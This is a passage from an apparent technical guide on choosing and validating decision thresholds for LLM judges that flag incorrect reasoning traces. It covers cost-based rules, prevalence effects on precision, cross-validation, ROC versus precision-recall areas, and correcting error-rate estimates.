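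Group error rates do not always fall as steadily as in the invented set. When a judge produces hundreds of distinct scores, each group contains only a few traces, so the rates jump up and down. An evaluator should then calculate the total cost at every threshold instead of stopping at the first group below the break-even rate. If two thresholds tie, Sheng and Ling choose the one with the flatter cost curve around it, because a small change in the scores will raise the cost less there.

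### Limits on false alarms, recall or reviews

Some applications have a hard limit instead of a cost ratio. If the limit is a cap on false alarms, the evaluator chooses the lowest threshold that stays within it. A cap suits a system that withholds flagged answers without human review, because each false alarm deprives a user of a correct answer. In the invented set, a cap of 0.10 gives a threshold of 0.20.

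An evaluator who sets a floor on recall takes the highest threshold that reaches it. Raising the floor from 0.85 to 0.90 lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 and doubles the false alarms from 40 to 80. A floor suits cases where a missed error could do serious damage and a flag leads only to another check. For medical tests, *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* similarly recommends high sensitivity (recall) for fast-growing diseases, and high specificity where a positive result would lead to a high-risk treatment.

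A review budget fixes the number of flags. Reviewing 20% of the invented set means checking 40 traces. The top two groups supply 22, and another 22 traces are tied at 0.20. Flagging every tied trace would create 44 reviews, four more than the budget allows, so the evaluator picks 18 of them at random. Taking them in file order could favour one type of problem. Expected recall is (18 + 18 × 10/22) / 40, or 0.65, and expected precision is also 0.65.

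The three limits differ in the labels they require. A cap on false alarms requires scores only for traces labeled correct, and a floor on recall requires scores only for traces labeled incorrect. The floor is usually the least reliable of the three because incorrect traces are scarce. An evaluator can set a budget without labels but needs them to measure the resulting recall.

A threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit on labelled traces may not do so on new ones. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, allow for this when they limit the share of wrong verdicts among those a judge is confident enough to give. For each candidate threshold, they use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper confidence bound on that share, and they accept the threshold only if the bound is within the limit.

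The same method can limit the error rate among traces that pass. At threshold 0.10, 5 of the 125 passed traces in the invented set are incorrect. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 8.2%, which exceeds a 5% limit even though the observed rate is 4%. At threshold 0.05, the observed rate is 2.4% and the bound is 7.5%. With only 200 labelled traces, no threshold that passes any traces has a bound below 5%.

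Badshah and colleagues also correct for trying several thresholds. Their 95% guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, and each additional threshold tried is another chance for one to pass by luck. Their stricter version divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds tried. With six thresholds, each bound would have to hold with 99.2% confidence.

Some tools also offer a rule that picks the point on the ROC curve closest to the top left corner, where recall is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. *ChatGPT-Enhanced ROC Analysis (CERA)*, a web tool for medical tests, includes it alongside J and minimum values for sensitivity or specificity. In the invented set, the rule picks a threshold of 0.10, as J does. The distance to the corner is 0.28 there, compared with 0.32 at 0.20. The distance formula squares the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the weight given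 to a miss relative to a false alarm changes along the curve. It is hard to think of an application that needs this.

### Why the test set should not choose the threshold

When an evaluator tries every threshold on the test traces and reports the best result, the choice of threshold depends partly on chance. If the incorrect traces in the sample happen to score slightly higher than usual, the search selects the threshold that benefits most from this. That threshold may still be a good one, but its recall, precision or F1 will on average be higher on those traces than on new ones.

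The scores of one or two traces can change which threshold is chosen. If two of the seven incorrect traces that scored 0.10 had scored 0.05, J at threshold 0.10 would fall from 0.625 to 0.575. The threshold with the highest J would then be 0.20, and the reported recall would be 0.70 instead of 0.875. The cost rule is even more sensitive. If one of the three incorrect traces that scored 0.05 had scored 0.02, the threshold it selects would move from 0.05 to 0.10.

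In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the bias on real data. They pooled questionnaire scores from 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated them as a whole population. In this population, J was highest at a threshold of 8, where sensitivity was 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, chose the threshold with the highest J in each sample, and compared its sensitivity in that sample with the population value of 80.4%.

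| People per sample | Expected cases | Average excess in sensitivity | Excess with the threshold fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The chosen thresholds ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Average specificity stayed within one point of the population value, probably because each sample contained about nine times as many people without depression as with it. Incorrect reasoning traces are usually the smaller class too, so recall is likewise the estimate most likely to be inaccurate for an LLM judge.

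Luck explains only part of the excess. A sample that picks a threshold of 6 has a higher sensitivity partly because a lower threshold really does catch more cases, though it also raises more false alarms. But sensitivity was also too high on average in the samples that picked exactly 8, the same threshold as in the population.

A simplified calculation shows how the bias depends on the number of traces. Suppose two neighbouring thresholds have exactly the same true J, and 15% of each class scores between them. In a sample of 40 incorrect and 160 correct traces, the difference between the two observed values of J has a standard deviation of

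√(0.15 × 0.85 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 160) = 0.063

Choosing the larger value raises the reported J by 0.4 standard deviations on average, which makes it 0.025 too high. With ten times as many traces of both kinds, the excess would be 0.008. Most of the variance comes from the 40 incorrect traces, so adding only correct ones would barely reduce it.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on the separate tuning set described earlier, as Collot and colleagues also recommend. The test results are then unbiased for that threshold, even if it was a poor choice. A threshold fixed by an earlier study needs no tuning set (last column of the table).

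Splitting the invented set in half would leave only about 20 incorrect traces for choosing the threshold and about 20 for testing it. Cross-validation uses every label for both. The evaluator divides the problems into five groups, or folds, chooses a threshold on four of them and applies it to the fifth, repeating this until each fold has been held out once. Every trace then has a verdict from a threshold that its own label did not influence, and the evaluator calculates recall and precision from all 200 verdicts. The five thresholds may differ, so these results describe the method of choosing a threshold rather than any single threshold. To set the threshold for deployment, the evaluator applies the same method to the full set.

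If the judge or probe learns from the labels, its scores on its training traces are also too good, and a threshold based on them will be misplaced. Out-of-fold scores avoid this. For each fold, the evaluator trains the judge or probe on the other folds and then scores the traces in that fold. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, do this for a probe that reads a language model's activations and detects whether an earlier step in an arithmetic problem contains a planted error. They derive three thresholds from the out-of-fold scores: the one with the highest J, 0.7 times that threshold, and the 99th percentile of clean traces' scores.

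The second of these caps false alarms at 1%. It gave nearly the same threshold as maximizing J, because the probe separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. When the classes overlap, as they do for the invented judge, the two rules give very different thresholds. The cap also requires estimating the 99th percentile of scores on clean traces, which is hard because with 500 clean traces the estimate depends on the five or so highest scores.

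In Goel and colleagues' main folds, versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and held-out parts, so they repeated the detection test with whole problems held out. The probe still detected the errors.

Out-of-fold scores prevent the probe from scoring traces it was trained on, but an evaluator who chooses a threshold and reports recall on the same scores still favors thresholds that did well by chance. Sheng and Ling avoid this with two layers of cross-validation. The inner layer produces out-of-fold scores and chooses the threshold, and the outer layer tests it on traces that were not used to train the classifier or choose the threshold.

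### When to set the threshold again

A threshold applies only to the scoring procedure it was chosen for. A new judge may rank the traces just as well but catch fewer errors at the old threshold, as in the earlier example of halved scores. Changing the prompt, letting the judge reason before its verdict or averaging more runs can also shift the scores. So can an update to the software that runs the model, as happened in the simulated support desk described earlier. After any such change, the evaluator should rescore the labelled tuning traces and choose a new threshold. This requires only computation, because the labels remain valid.

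Changing the definition of "incorrect" invalidates the labels. An evaluator who switches from step labels to final-answer labels must relabel the traces, and may find that no threshold on the old score works. Goel and colleagues' probe, for example, detected planted errors almost perfectly but was close to chance at predicting whether an error would lead to a wrong final answer.

A change in prevalence affects only some rules for choosing the threshold. In the earlier example, multiplying the number of correct traces by ten lowers prevalence from 0.20 to 0.024.

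| Rule | Threshold at prevalence 0.20 | Threshold at prevalence 0.024 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum J | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum F1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Minimum cost, 19 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| False-alarm rate at most 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Recall at least 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Review 20% of traces | 0.40, plus part of the next group | 0.20, plus part of the next group |

Youden's J, the false-alarm cap and the recall floor depend only on rates within each class, so their thresholds stay the same when the share of incorrect traces falls. Smits objects to this in the case of J. Maximizing J now implies that a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms, up from 4, so a deployer for whom a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms should flag fewer traces than J's threshold does.

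If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, the evaluator can update the cost rule without new labels. Elkan derives a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

The odds of an error in the whole set fall from 1/4 to 1/40, so every group's odds fall by a factor of ten. For the group scored 0.10, they fall from 7/24 to 7/240, giving an error rate of 0.028. That is below the break-even rate of 0.05, so the judge should now pass this group. For the group scored 0.20, the new error rate is 10/130, or 0.077, which is still above break-even, so the judge should still flag that group.

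The formula assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. This can fail when the mix of problems gets harder. It may also fail when the traces come from a new model, because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes, and those it makes may be harder to spot. The evaluator then needs fresh labels for both classes.

Tracking the share of traces flagged can reveal a change between rounds of labelling without new labels. At threshold 0.20 the invented judge flags 22% of traces, and a lasting move to 30% would mean that the traces or the judge had changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If prevalence fell to 0.10 while the false-alarm rate rose to 0.167, the judge would still flag 22% of traces at a recall of 0.70, but about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms instead of one third.

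## Precision and recall when the share of incorrect traces changes

A judge can keep the recall and false-alarm rate it had on the test set and still raise mostly false alarms in deployment, because precision also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect traces. If a share π of the traces is incorrect, a judge with recall R and false-alarm rate F flags πR of all traces rightly and (1 − π)F wrongly, so

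precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At threshold 0.20, the invented judge has a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The table applies these rates to 10,000 traces.

| Incorrect traces | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Error rate among passed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 500 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 20% | 1,400 | 800 | 0.64 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 350 | 950 | 0.27 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 70 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.3% |

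The same formula is simpler in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds of an error in the whole set × R / F

For this judge, R / F is 7. When 1% of traces are incorrect, the odds of an error are 1 to 99, and a flag raises them only to 7 to 99. Raising the threshold to 0.70 increases R / F to 32, but precision at 1% prevalence is still only 0.24, and the judge now misses 80% of the errors. For half of the flags to be right at this prevalence, R / F has to be 99, which at a recall of 0.70 requires a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. The invented set is too small to test for a rate that low, because one false alarm among its 160 correct traces is already a rate of 0.6%.

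### From a balanced benchmark to a strong model

Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave their judges eight responses per problem from each model, four correct and four incorrect where possible. This balance doesn't distort their results, because they report the acceptance rate for correct responses and the rejection rate for incorrect ones separately. Precision from such a set would be misleading. If a judge had a precision of 0.88 on a balanced benchmark and was then used on a model that errs 5% of the time, nearly three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

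A precision of 0.27 may be acceptable for reviewing flagged traces but not for automatically withholding flagged answers. A reviewer would check 1,300 flagged traces to find 350 errors, or 3.7 checks per error, compared with 20 per error when picking traces at random. Automatic withholding would block 950 correct answers to stop 350 wrong ones.

These projections assume that the judge catches the strong model's errors as often as it caught those in the benchmark, but it probably catches them less often. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judge one another's solutions. As the model writing the solutions got stronger, the judges rejected substantially fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by the verifiers that developers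 use in training, reports that one verifier's recall on incorrect responses fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model under test got stronger. That verifier works without a reference answer.

If the invented judge's recall fell to 0.17 and its false-alarm rate stayed at 0.10, its precision at 5% prevalence would be 0.08, compared with 0.05 for flagging traces at random.

Selection may be part of the explanation. A model that improves probably stops making obvious slips first, so a larger share of its remaining errors are plausible arguments with a hidden flaw. The judge may also share the model's misconceptions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this by giving each wrong output its own probability of getting past the judge. Two judges can each have a recall of 0.50 if one has a 50% chance of catching each error on any run, while the other always catches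 the same half of the errors and never catches the rest. Running the first judge three times and flagging a trace if any run flags it would raise recall to 0.875, but doing the same with the second would leave it at 0.50. The paper concludes that the miss rate must be measured on errors made by the model being judged, because a judge can do well on planted or borrowed errors and still consistently miss many of that model's own.

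False alarms can also increase if users give the strong model harder questions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges recognised correct answers less often on hard problems, while difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. The verifier in *Checking the Checkers* rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. At a recall of 0.70 and a prevalence of 5%, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.49 lowers precision from 0.27 to 0.07.

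### How many correct traces a precision estimate needs

When errors are rare, small differences in the false-alarm rate have a large effect on precision. That is why the step-checking judge in *trajectory-judge*, which flagged none of the 100 clean runs, could have a precision of either 1.00 or 0.55 at 5% faults. The lower figure combines its recall of 85.7% on all planted faults with the 3.6% upper limit on its false-alarm rate:

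0.05 × 0.857 / (0.05 × 0.857 + 0.95 × 0.0362) = 0.55

The formula also shows that precision of at least 0.90 at this recall and prevalence requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. It would take about 735 clean runs with no false alarms to bring the upper limit on that rate down to 0.5%. If only 1% of runs were faulty, it would take about 3,800 clean runs to show the same precision.

The judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61.3% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. Because three quarters of the runs in the test set were faulty, its precision was about 0.85. The paper's projected precision for the same judge is 0.09 if 5% of runs are faulty. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs and had an F1 of 0.85, about the same as flagging every run in that set would give. If 5% of runs were faulty, flagging every run would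 give an F1 of 0.10.

Rules for combining several verdicts also need to be checked by their projected precision. In the same paper, the step-checking judge also gave three verdicts on each run. Flagging a run when any of the three verdicts flagged it, instead of at least two, raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. Recall rose too little to compensate, so projected precision if 5% of runs are faulty fell from 0.82 to 0.70.

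### Balanced accuracy or F1

F1 varies with prevalence because precision does. Collot and colleagues conclude that F1 is a poor way to choose between judges and recommend balanced accuracy, the mean of recall on the two classes, which equals (J + 1) / 2. One of their examples compares two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 (8.3%) are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
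|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher on F1 and accuracy, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because they want to compare how often different models commit violations. The difference between the shares a judge flags for two models is J times the difference between their true violation rates. J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A preserves more of the true difference.

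This argument leaves out noise, and A's extra false alarms make its flagged share noisier. If a judge flags a share s of the responses, a single verdict has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.40 for A and 0.32 for B. Dividing J by this gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so with the same number of responses the two judges distinguish two models with violation rates near 8.3% almost equally well. Near 2%, B does better, with 1.76 against A's 1.69.

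Collot and colleagues also simulated the choice of judge 100,000 times. Each simulation had five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges with random recall and false-alarm rates between 0 and 1. They defined the best judge as the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly by the share it flagged for each model.

| Measure used to choose | Best judge chosen | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
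|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy wins clearly at this task, and its lead was largest when violations were rare in the labelled set. But uniform random rates make half of the simulated judges worse than chance. Balanced accuracy gives every such judge a score below 0.5, whereas F1 can prefer one that flags nearly everything. Real candidates are seldom that bad, so the margin in practice could be quite different. (The paper's main text and appendix also disagree about the sample sizes behind these figures.)

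The choice between the judges depends more on the task than on the margin between their scores. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. For someone who acts on each flag and does not need to rank models, A is better only if a miss is worse than four false alarms. At this prevalence, a miss has the same weight as 917 / 83, or about 11, false alarms in J, but only a little over three in F1. A therefore scores higher on J, and B scores higher on F1.

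The number of extra false alarms per extra violation caught also depends on prevalence, although balanced accuracy does not. If both judges kept their detection and false-alarm rates but only 2% of responses were violations, A would raise about 18 additional false alarms for each additional violation it caught. At 50%, it would raise roughly one for every three. Balanced accuracy is useful for describing a judge, but a deployer can't use it alone to choose between judges, because it stays constant while this ratio changes fiftyfold. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that recall or false alarms matter more in some applications, and they advise inspecting the confusion matrix as well.

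### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A similar disagreement concerns measures that cover every threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves can mislead readers when positives are rare. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one threshold, it found 500 of the positives and had a false-alarm rate of 0.16 in both cases, so the point on the ROC curve did not move. But false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600, and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, a drop that the precision-recall curve shows.

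Their second objection is that AUROC can miss differences at the top of the ranking. Two of their simulated classifiers had an AUROC of 0.8, but one put far more positives among its highest scores. The precision-recall curves showed this difference.

AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve also ranked tools differently in a test of software that searches for genes of microRNAs, which are short regulatory molecules. One test set contained 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%. The tool RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. MiRFinder had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106, compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. A biologist who planned to test only the top candidates in the laboratory would have chosen the wrong tool by relying on AUROC.

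McDermott and colleagues, who deny that rare positives are a reason to prefer the precision-recall area, rest their case on a theorem that expresses both areas as averages over the positives. Set the threshold at the score of each incorrect trace in turn, and let F be the false-alarm rate there and m the share of all traces flagged. If no scores tie, then

AUROC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / m)

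The precision-recall area differs from AUROC only in the constant (1 − π) and the division by m. In the invented set, m is 0.045 at threshold 0.70 and 0.59 at threshold 0.05, so this division multiplies the false-alarm rate by 22 at 0.70 and by 1.7 at 0.05. AUROC gives the false-alarm rate the same weight at both thresholds.

McDermott and colleagues base the choice of metric on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows the application, and also where misses are especially harmful, because the errors worth fixing then have low scores. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve where false alarms are especially harmful and only the top of the ranking gets attention, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. A deployer who can review 5% of a model's answers is in a similar position.

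They also tested the claim that the precision-recall area favours groups with more positives. They simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to improve either AUROC or the precision-recall area. Improving AUROC helped both groups about equally. Improving the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic simulation it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias appeared as the difference in prevalence grew.

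McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim the area under the precision-recall curve is better when positives are rare. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The source these papers cite most often recommends looking at the precision-recall curve, not comparing the areas under it. Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument is also strongest for looking at the curve, because readers can't find the precision at the recall they need from the area alone.

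Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, answer the first objection with a simulation. One point on their ROC curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 when there are nine negatives per positive, and 0.39 when there are 99. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate both precisions from that point's recall and false-alarm rate, so the ROC curve loses no information. They answer the second objection with partial AUROC. Calculated up to a false-alarm rate of 0.10, it separated two classifiers with the same full AUROC and gave the same result at every prevalence.

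Subtracting the prevalence from the area under the precision-recall curve, or dividing the area by the prevalence, does not make datasets comparable. For instance, the invented judge's average precision is 3.3 times the chance level at a prevalence of 0.20, but 9.1 times the chance level when there are ten times as many correct traces. A detector's improvement over chance is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence.

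AUROC stayed constant in these simulations because Richardson and colleagues kept each class's score distribution fixed, but these distributions usually differ between real test sets. Of Saito and Rehmsmeier's two test sets, MiRFinder's AUROC was 0.772 on the harder one and 0.992 on the other, where the false candidates were shuffled copies of real genes. An evaluator can avoid most of the dispute by measuring recall and the false-alarm rate on traces from the model being judged, then calculating precision at the share of incorrect traces expected in use.

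### Estimating the error rate from the flags

That prevalence is often unknown, and it is tempting to use the share of traces flagged as an estimate. The share is biased, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors:

flagged share = R × π + F × (1 − π)

With a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the judge flags 13% of traces when 5% are incorrect and 10.6% when 1% are. Two models with these error rates would therefore have almost the same flagged share, even though one makes five times as many errors as the other. The flagged share overstates the error rate in both cases, but it understates the rate when half of the traces are incorrect, because the judge then flags only 40%. The two are equal only when false alarms balance misses, which for this judge happens when 25% of traces are incorrect.

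*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

A flagged share of 0.13 gives (0.13 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.05, the true share of incorrect traces. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction and illustrates the bias with a judge that has these same two rates, though it takes correct responses as the positive class. The denominator R − F is Youden's J. If the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate F, the estimate is negative and is usually reported as zero.

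The corrected estimate is much less certain than the flagged share. Suppose the judge flags 13% of 2,000 new traces, and its recall and false-alarm rate were estimated from the 40 incorrect and 160 correct traces of the invented set. The standard error is 0.75 percentage points for the flagged share and about 4 points for the corrected error rate, whose 95% interval runs from 0 to about 13%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so when errors are rare, labelling more correct traces narrows the interval far more than labelling more incorrect ones. With 1,600 correct traces, the standard error of the corrected rate would fall to about 1.8 points.

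A weak judge has a small J, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) also warns against using a judge's rates measured on one model to correct results for another. Fiedler had two judges assess answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
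|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. A judge's leniency towards its own family of models can't fully explain the gap, since Mistral Large had it too. In mathematics, the 95% intervals for the differences include zero. Using one set of rates for the models in the biology data gave a difference between them in the wrong direction, with high confidence.

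For example, suppose a judge has a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 on model A, which errs 20% of the time. Model B errs 25% of the time, but its errors are harder to spot, so the judge's recall on B is 0.40, with the same false-alarm rate. The judge flags 22% of A's traces and 17.5% of B's. Correcting both figures with the judge's recall and false-alarm rate on A gives estimated error rates of 20% for A and 12.5% for B, so B appears to be better when it is worse. Collot and colleagues note that their argument for balanced accuracy also assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model.

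Fiedler's remedy is to label some traces from each model, then check that J is large enough and that the difference in J is close to zero. An interval that includes zero is necessary but not sufficient, because a small sample gives a wide interval. In his simulations, a method called PPI++ coped better with weak judges. It starts from the error rate in a labelled sample of the model's own traces and uses the judge only to adjust it:

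estimate = labelled error rate + λ × (flagged share of unlabelled traces − flagged share of labelled traces)

For example, 6% of 200 labelled traces might be incorrect, and the judge might flag 15% of those 200 and 13% of the unlabelled traces. With λ = 0.25, the estimated share of incorrect traces is then 0.06 + 0.25 × (0.13 − 0.15) = 0.055. λ is chosen to reduce the variance of the estimate, so when the judge's flags carry little information, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the labelled rate.

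A deployer who only needs the precision can skip the correction and label a random sample of flagged traces. If 27 of 100 are incorrect, precision is 0.27, with an interval from about 0.18 to 0.36. Checking recall in deployment takes far more work, because reviewers must find errors among the traces that passed. For the invented judge, about one in 58 passed traces would be a missed error at a prevalence of 5%, and about one in 300 at 1%.

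## Why a judge that ranks well can give lopsided verdicts

A judge can rank most incorrect traces above most correct ones and still call nearly every trace correct. The ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while the verdicts depend on where the threshold is set. Often nobody has chosen that threshold. The judge is asked whether the trace is correct and writes the more probable answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

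In the invented set, the judge's AUROC is 0.884, but only nine traces score above 0.5, and eight of them are incorrect. At that threshold, the verdicts have a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.20 and a Youden's J of 0.19, compared with a J of 0.625 at the best threshold, 0.10. Of the 32 incorrect traces that the judge misses at 0.5, 27 score higher than 120 of the 160 correct traces.

Those traces score below 0.5 partly because the judge's scores are too low and partly because errors are rare enough that even a well-calibrated judge would score many incorrect traces below 0.5. Replacing each score with the actual error rate of its group separates the two effects.

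| Judge's score | Actual error rate | Incorrect traces | Verdict from the score | Verdict from the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.889 | 8 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 0.40 | 0.769 | 10 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 0.20 | 0.455 | 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.10 | 0.226 | 7 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.05 | 0.070 | 3 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 2 | Correct | Correct |

With accurate probabilities, recall rises only from 0.20 to 0.45. A calibrated judge would still pass the other 22 incorrect traces because they belong to groups in which most traces are correct. Passing them is reasonable if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but wrong if a miss is several times worse.

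### The AUROC of a bare verdict

A bare verdict is a score with two values, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, so it has an AUROC of its own. (This is different from the verdict AUROC described earlier, which measures whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.) Let R be recall and F the false-alarm rate. A random incorrect trace gets the higher value than a random correct one with probability R(1 − F). The two tie if the judge flags both, with probability RF, or passes both, with probability (1 − R)(1 − F). Ties count one half, so

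AUROC = R(1 − F) + ½[RF + (1 − R)(1 − F)] = (1 + R − F) / 2

This is balanced accuracy, which is 0.597 for the invented judge's verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.813 at 0.10. The full scores have an AUROC of 0.884, so reducing them to two values lowers the figure by 0.07 even at the best threshold, 0.10, and using 0.5 instead lowers it by another 0.22.

Gulati and Wunder give both AUROCs for three models that judged their own answers.

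| Model and benchmark | AUROC: bare verdict | AUROC: token score | J of the verdict | Best J on the token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.41 | At least 0.45 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.16 | At least 0.50 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.09 | At least 0.22 |
| Gemma, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.20 | At least 0.40 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.23 | At least 0.45 |
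| Llama, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.04 | At least 0.22 |

The J of each verdict is twice its AUROC minus 1. The last column follows from the token score's AUROC. If J never exceeded some value j, recall could never exceed F + j, and the area under the ROC curve could be at most 1 − (1 − j)²/2. Turning this round gives

best J ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

A high AUROC therefore guarantees that a good threshold exists on the same data. For Qwen on GSM8K, some threshold gives three times the J of its verdicts. Llama would also gain from a better threshold, but its token score ranks answers poorly, so the guarantee is weak. Gemma's verdicts on GSM8K may already be close to the best available. These thresholds were chosen on the test answers, so J would be slightly lower on new answers.

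The gap also matters for comparisons between methods. On Qwen's GSM8K answers, the activation probe has an AUROC of 0.858, which is far above the bare verdict's 0.582 but slightly below the 0.873 of the token score from the same judging pass as the verdict.

Balanced accuracy does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A value of 0.582 fits a judge that catches 16% of errors with no false alarms, or one that catches every error but also flags 84% of correct answers. Gulati and Wunder do not report the two rates separately, but their review results narrow the possibilities for Qwen on GSM8K. The 66 answers with the worst token scores included 33 of the 107 wrong answers and 33 of the 1,212 correct ones. Flagging those 66 would give a J (the share of errors caught minus the share of correct answers flagged) of 0.28, higher than the verdicts' 0.16, so the verdicts almost certainly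 flag either fewer than 66 answers or a large majority of the 1,319. Leniency is more plausible for a model assessing its own work, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

### Which way verdicts lean

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that most of the language models they tested were lenient judges. They asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, usually because it suggested a wrong correction. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

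With invalid feedback as the positive class, a judge exactly at those limits has a recall of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04. Its accuracy would be about 91%, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It was stricter, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The largest error in the study was also in the strict direction, with one judge's verdicts implying that 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus was valid, when the human figure was 92.8%.

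One very weak judge also seems to lean towards rejection. Llama-3.2-1B was the least accurate judge that Laddha and colleagues tested. Even with a reference answer in its prompt, it gave the right verdict on only 31.5% of GSM8K solutions when limited to ten tokens. About 89% of those solutions were correct, so it accepted at most about 35% of the correct ones. It probably rejected most of the rest, though some of those verdicts may have been unreadable, as 6% of its output was across all benchmarks.

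The prompt can push a judge toward accepting or rejecting answers. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient, the accuracy of its quick verdicts fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it began to accept wrong answers. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered the accuracy of its reasoned verdicts from 87.6% to 75.7%, which the researchers attribute to rejections of correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts changed by less than 0.2 points under any of six such instructions. Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts became more accurate under both the strict and the lenient instruction, so such instructions are an unreliable way to adjust a threshold.

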